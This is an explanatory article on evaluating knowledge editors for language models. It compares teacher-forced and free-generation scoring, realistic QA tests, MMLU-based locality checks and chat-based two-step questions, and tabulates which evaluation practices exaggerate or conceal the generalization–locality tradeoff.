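Teacher forcing also affects generalization and reliability scores. Suppose a damaged model answers "Michelangelo" when asked who painted the Mona Lisa. The evaluator then supplies the correct first word, "Leonardo", and the model predicts "da". Given "Leonardo da", it predicts "Vinci". The model scores 67% because two of its three predictions are correct, even though it would have answered "Michelangelo" without the supplied words.

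For a correct answer with tokens y₁ to yₙ and a question x, the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_{w} P(w \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1}) = y_i\Big]$$

In free generation, the model's own earlier words replace y₁ to yᵢ₋₁, so one early mistake can ruin the rest of the answer.

*Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (Wan, Lao and colleagues, 2025) reports every score under both protocols. Its editor, MeG, adds a single neuron to the model and generates new weights for that neuron for each question. A gate switches the neuron off when the question seems unrelated to any edit. The table gives percentages for Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, after 1,024 zsRE edits. MALMEN is a trained editor in the style of MEND. Locality here is agreement with the unedited model's answers.

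| Editor | Generalization: free | Generalization: forced | Locality: free | Locality: forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fine-tuning | 83.49 | 91.04 | 10.15 | 53.13 |
| MEMIT | 69.34 | 84.10 | 23.63 | 69.38 |
| MALMEN | 84.27 | 93.01 | 19.14 | 82.25 |
| MeG | 80.37 | 87.24 | 88.67 | 95.75 |

For the three editors that change existing weights, teacher forcing raised generalization scores by 8 to 15 points and locality scores by 43 to 63. MALMEN also looks more local than MEMIT under teacher forcing but slightly less local in free generation.

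The 10.15% figure for fine-tuning probably overstates the damage, though, because an answer counts as unchanged only if it is identical to the old one, and a single different word can fail it. On CounterFact, MEMIT's generalization scores were almost identical under the two protocols (49.9% and 49.7%), as expected if most of the new answers are a single token. Its locality scores were still far apart (17.6% and 63.3%), perhaps because the old answers were longer.

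Switching from teacher forcing to free generation can lower or raise an editing method's scores. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) reports results under both after long sequences of edits to Llama-3.1-8B, made one at a time. For AlphaEdit on zsRE, switching to free generation lowered generalization from 82.0% to 45.1% and locality from 38.4% to 18.7%. On questions from MQuAKE, the same switch raised AlphaEdit's generalization slightly, from 49.7% to 51.4%, and GRACE's locality from 57.1% to 71.4%.

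### From 96% to 38.5%

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well editors correct real mistakes. They built a benchmark, QAEdit, of 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets, and edited Llama-2-7b-chat on the questions it had got wrong. Earlier papers had reported success rates of around 96%. Under a realistic test, six editors averaged 38.5%, even though each model received only one edit.

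The two kinds of test differ in four ways:

| | Usual editing test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | the bare question | instructions, then the question |
| Generation | teacher forcing | free |
| End of the answer | at the length of the correct answer | where the model would normally stop |
| Scoring | share of matching tokens | a language model judges the whole answer |

To find out whether the new questions or the new test caused the drop, they ran both tests on older benchmarks too. These are average percentages over three models and up to six editors:

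| Benchmark | Reliability: usual | Reliability: realistic | Generalization: usual | Generalization: realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 95.6 | 43.8 | 79.2 | 40.0 |
| CounterFact | 96.5 | 55.7 | 40.5 | 28.3 |
| QAEdit | 95.6 | 38.9 | 77.9 | 35.1 |

The scores fell on every benchmark, so most of the drop comes from the test. Yang and colleagues mainly blame teacher forcing and cutting off the answer, because both use information about the correct answer that no real user would supply.

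Two editors, GRACE and WISE, account for much of the average decline. They often gave the right answer and then went on to make false statements, which the usual test cuts off. GRACE's reliability on zsRE fell from over 98% to under 4% on all three models. Without these two editors, average realistic reliability on zsRE is 64% instead of 44%. Adding instructions before the question also lowered GRACE's reliability on Llama 3 8B from 99.8% to 41.2% with the other three conditions unchanged, probably because the instructions moved the prompt's internal vector outside the radius of the stored edit.

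Some generalization scores rose, including ROME's from 42.2% to 49.1% and MEMIT's from 51.6% to 55.7% on CounterFact with Llama 3 8B. A strict token match can reject a paraphrased answer that a judge would accept. Locality stayed high after single edits, so this experiment gives more evidence of overstated success than of hidden side effects. After 1,000 sequential edits, average success fell to about 10%.

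Tests that use free generation also need a sound way to recognise a correct answer. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, compared four editors on GPT-J, making 16 edits at a time. On CounterFact, MEMIT ranked first by preference scoring (86.6%), third when the test searched the generated text for the expected answer, and last by token match (31.2%).

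Searching the generated text for the expected answer can count an answer that the model never gave. For the prompt "Alcide De Gasperi worked in", the expected answer was "Rome". The model wrote that De Gasperi had worked in the Italian Parliament, and a few sentences later that he was born in Rome, so the test marked it correct. Pohl and colleagues checked 200 examples by hand and found that these false matches became more common as the text grew beyond about 30 tokens.

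### General exams as a test of locality

Researchers can also look for side effects by giving the edited model a general exam such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Those who edit models with whole passages of text have relied on MMLU to measure locality. Xiong, Tan and Chen (2025), in *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?*, compared MMLU with a direct check of how much a model's answers to unrelated questions had changed.

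The table shows changes in percentage points for Llama 3 8B on one of the paper's two benchmarks. AnyEdit is an editor for long texts, and the fine-tuning method is the paper's own. The unedited model scores 100 on both similarity of meaning and overlap of wording.

| Editor | MMLU accuracy | Similarity of meaning | Overlap of wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| fine-tuning | −0.2 | −18.9 | −50.0 |
| AlphaEdit | −0.4 | −15.3 | −36.9 |
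| ROME | −0.5 | −21.5 | −52.1 |
| AnyEdit | −1.6 | −13.8 | −39.8 |

Across both benchmarks, every editor changed MMLU accuracy by less than two points, while the direct measures fell by 14 to 63 points. AnyEdit did worst on MMLU and best on similarity of meaning. With only a few MMLU questions per edit, differences of about a point could be due to chance. A model can also keep choosing the right option after its written answers have changed a lot.

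The direct measures can instead overstate the damage, especially word overlap, which falls even when a model says the same thing in other words. The true damage probably lies between the small and large numbers in the two columns, and the drop in similarity of meaning is the better guide to it.

### Two-step questions in an ordinary chat

Most tests of ripple effects have a model complete a sentence, although people mostly use language models by chatting. Ye and colleagues used two-step questions in their chat test, and ROME on Qwen3.5-9B scored 65.8 out of 100.

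After the edit that changes Spike Hughes's origin to Philadelphia, the model is asked which famous food people associate with the city he comes from, and the correct answer is cheesesteaks. The prompt used the model's default chat format and didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored each reply from 0 to 5, with 5 for clearly reasoning from the new fact and 0 for relying on the old one. Human raters scored 100 of the replies, and their scores correlated closely with DeepSeek's (0.88).

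The same edited model did much worse on the completion tests. The edit heavily damaged the subject's other facts, and the new object scored higher than the correct answer on 30% of the two-step questions, up from 5% before editing.

Ye and colleagues attribute the chat result to the model's ability to combine the edited fact with others it knows:

$$\text{country}(\text{city}(\text{Eiffel Tower})) = \text{country}(\text{Rome}) = \text{Italy}$$

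The editor only has to get the inner step right. In a chat, the model can write out that step first, whereas in a completion test it must answer "Italy" immediately. A completion test can even count the inner step as a mistake, because it scores a high probability for "Rome" as overfitting.

The replies fit this account fairly well. Among correct replies, 81% worked through the first fact and then the second, close to the unedited model's 75%. Scores were also mostly all-or-nothing, as one would expect if the model either finds the new fact and reasons from it or misses it. Of all replies, 57% got a 5 and 24% got a 0.

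The evidence that better reasoning produces better generalization is weaker. ROME's score rose to 65.8 across four models of increasing ability, but it was already 49.6 on the least capable, which has only half a billion parameters. The choice of editor made a larger difference. On Llama-3.1-8B, in the same chat format, ROME scored 55.0 and MEND scored 9.6.

The two tests also differ in both prompt format and metric, since the completion test compares probabilities and the chat test has a judge read whole replies. Their results conflict less than they seem to. If the new object is more probable than the correct answer on 30% of two-step completions, the correct answer is at least as probable on the other 70%.

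Ye and colleagues measured locality only with completion probabilities, so they retested only the generalization half of the tradeoff in chat. One of their examples suggests that locality needs testing there too. After a MEMIT edit changed the original language of the play *Mariana Pineda* from Spanish to Tamil, the model applied the new fact by correctly listing places where Tamil is an official language, but it also got the work's genre wrong, calling it a "Tamil epic poem".

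Reasoning could help or hurt locality. A model that works through a question about the tower's height might recover the right figure despite a bias towards "Rome". It might also draw further conclusions from a fact that the edit unintentionally changed.

### Which faults exaggerate the tradeoff, and which conceal it

A test exaggerates the tradeoff if it understates generalization or locality, and hides it if it fails to detect losses in either.

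| Practice | Usual effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testing consequences only by sentence completion | exaggerates | The model has no room to reason from the new fact |
| Requiring exactly the same text as before the edit | exaggerates | Harmless rewording counts as damage |
| Listing a fact as fixed when the edit should change it | exaggerates | A correct inference counts as damage |
| Comparing only the old and new objects | conceals | A wrong third answer passes |
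| Using a general exam for locality | conceals | The questions are far from the edit |
| Cutting off the answer at the correct length | conceals | False statements after that point don't count |
| Teacher forcing | mostly conceals | The test repairs the model's early mistakes |
| Matching a reference answer | either | The model may never have known the fact, or the edits may have taught it the expected format |
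| Searching generated text for an answer | either | A chance match can pass a wrong answer, and a different spelling can fail a right one |
| Stating the edit before the question, as CounterFact+ does | either | It reveals hidden damage, but unedited models also lose points |

Some of these faults affect one side of the tradeoff more than the other. In the Phi-2 results, teacher forcing hid far more lost locality than lost generalization, so a paper that uses it throughout will tend to understate how much locality is lost when generalization is strong. A paper that tests consequences by completion and locality by identical text has the opposite bias.

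MeG's gate allows a direct check of how much the protocol matters, because Wan and colleagues varied its threshold and scored both properties both ways. Loosening the gate from 0.05 to 0.3 on Phi-2 changed the scores as follows:

| Protocol | Generalization | Locality | Locality lost per point of generalization gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| free generation | 78.7 → 82.1 | 92.1 → 81.2 | 3.2 |
| teacher forcing | 86.1 → 88.3 | 97.0 → 92.6 | 2.0 |

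The tradeoff appears under both protocols, but each point of generalization costs over half as much again when the model writes its own answers.
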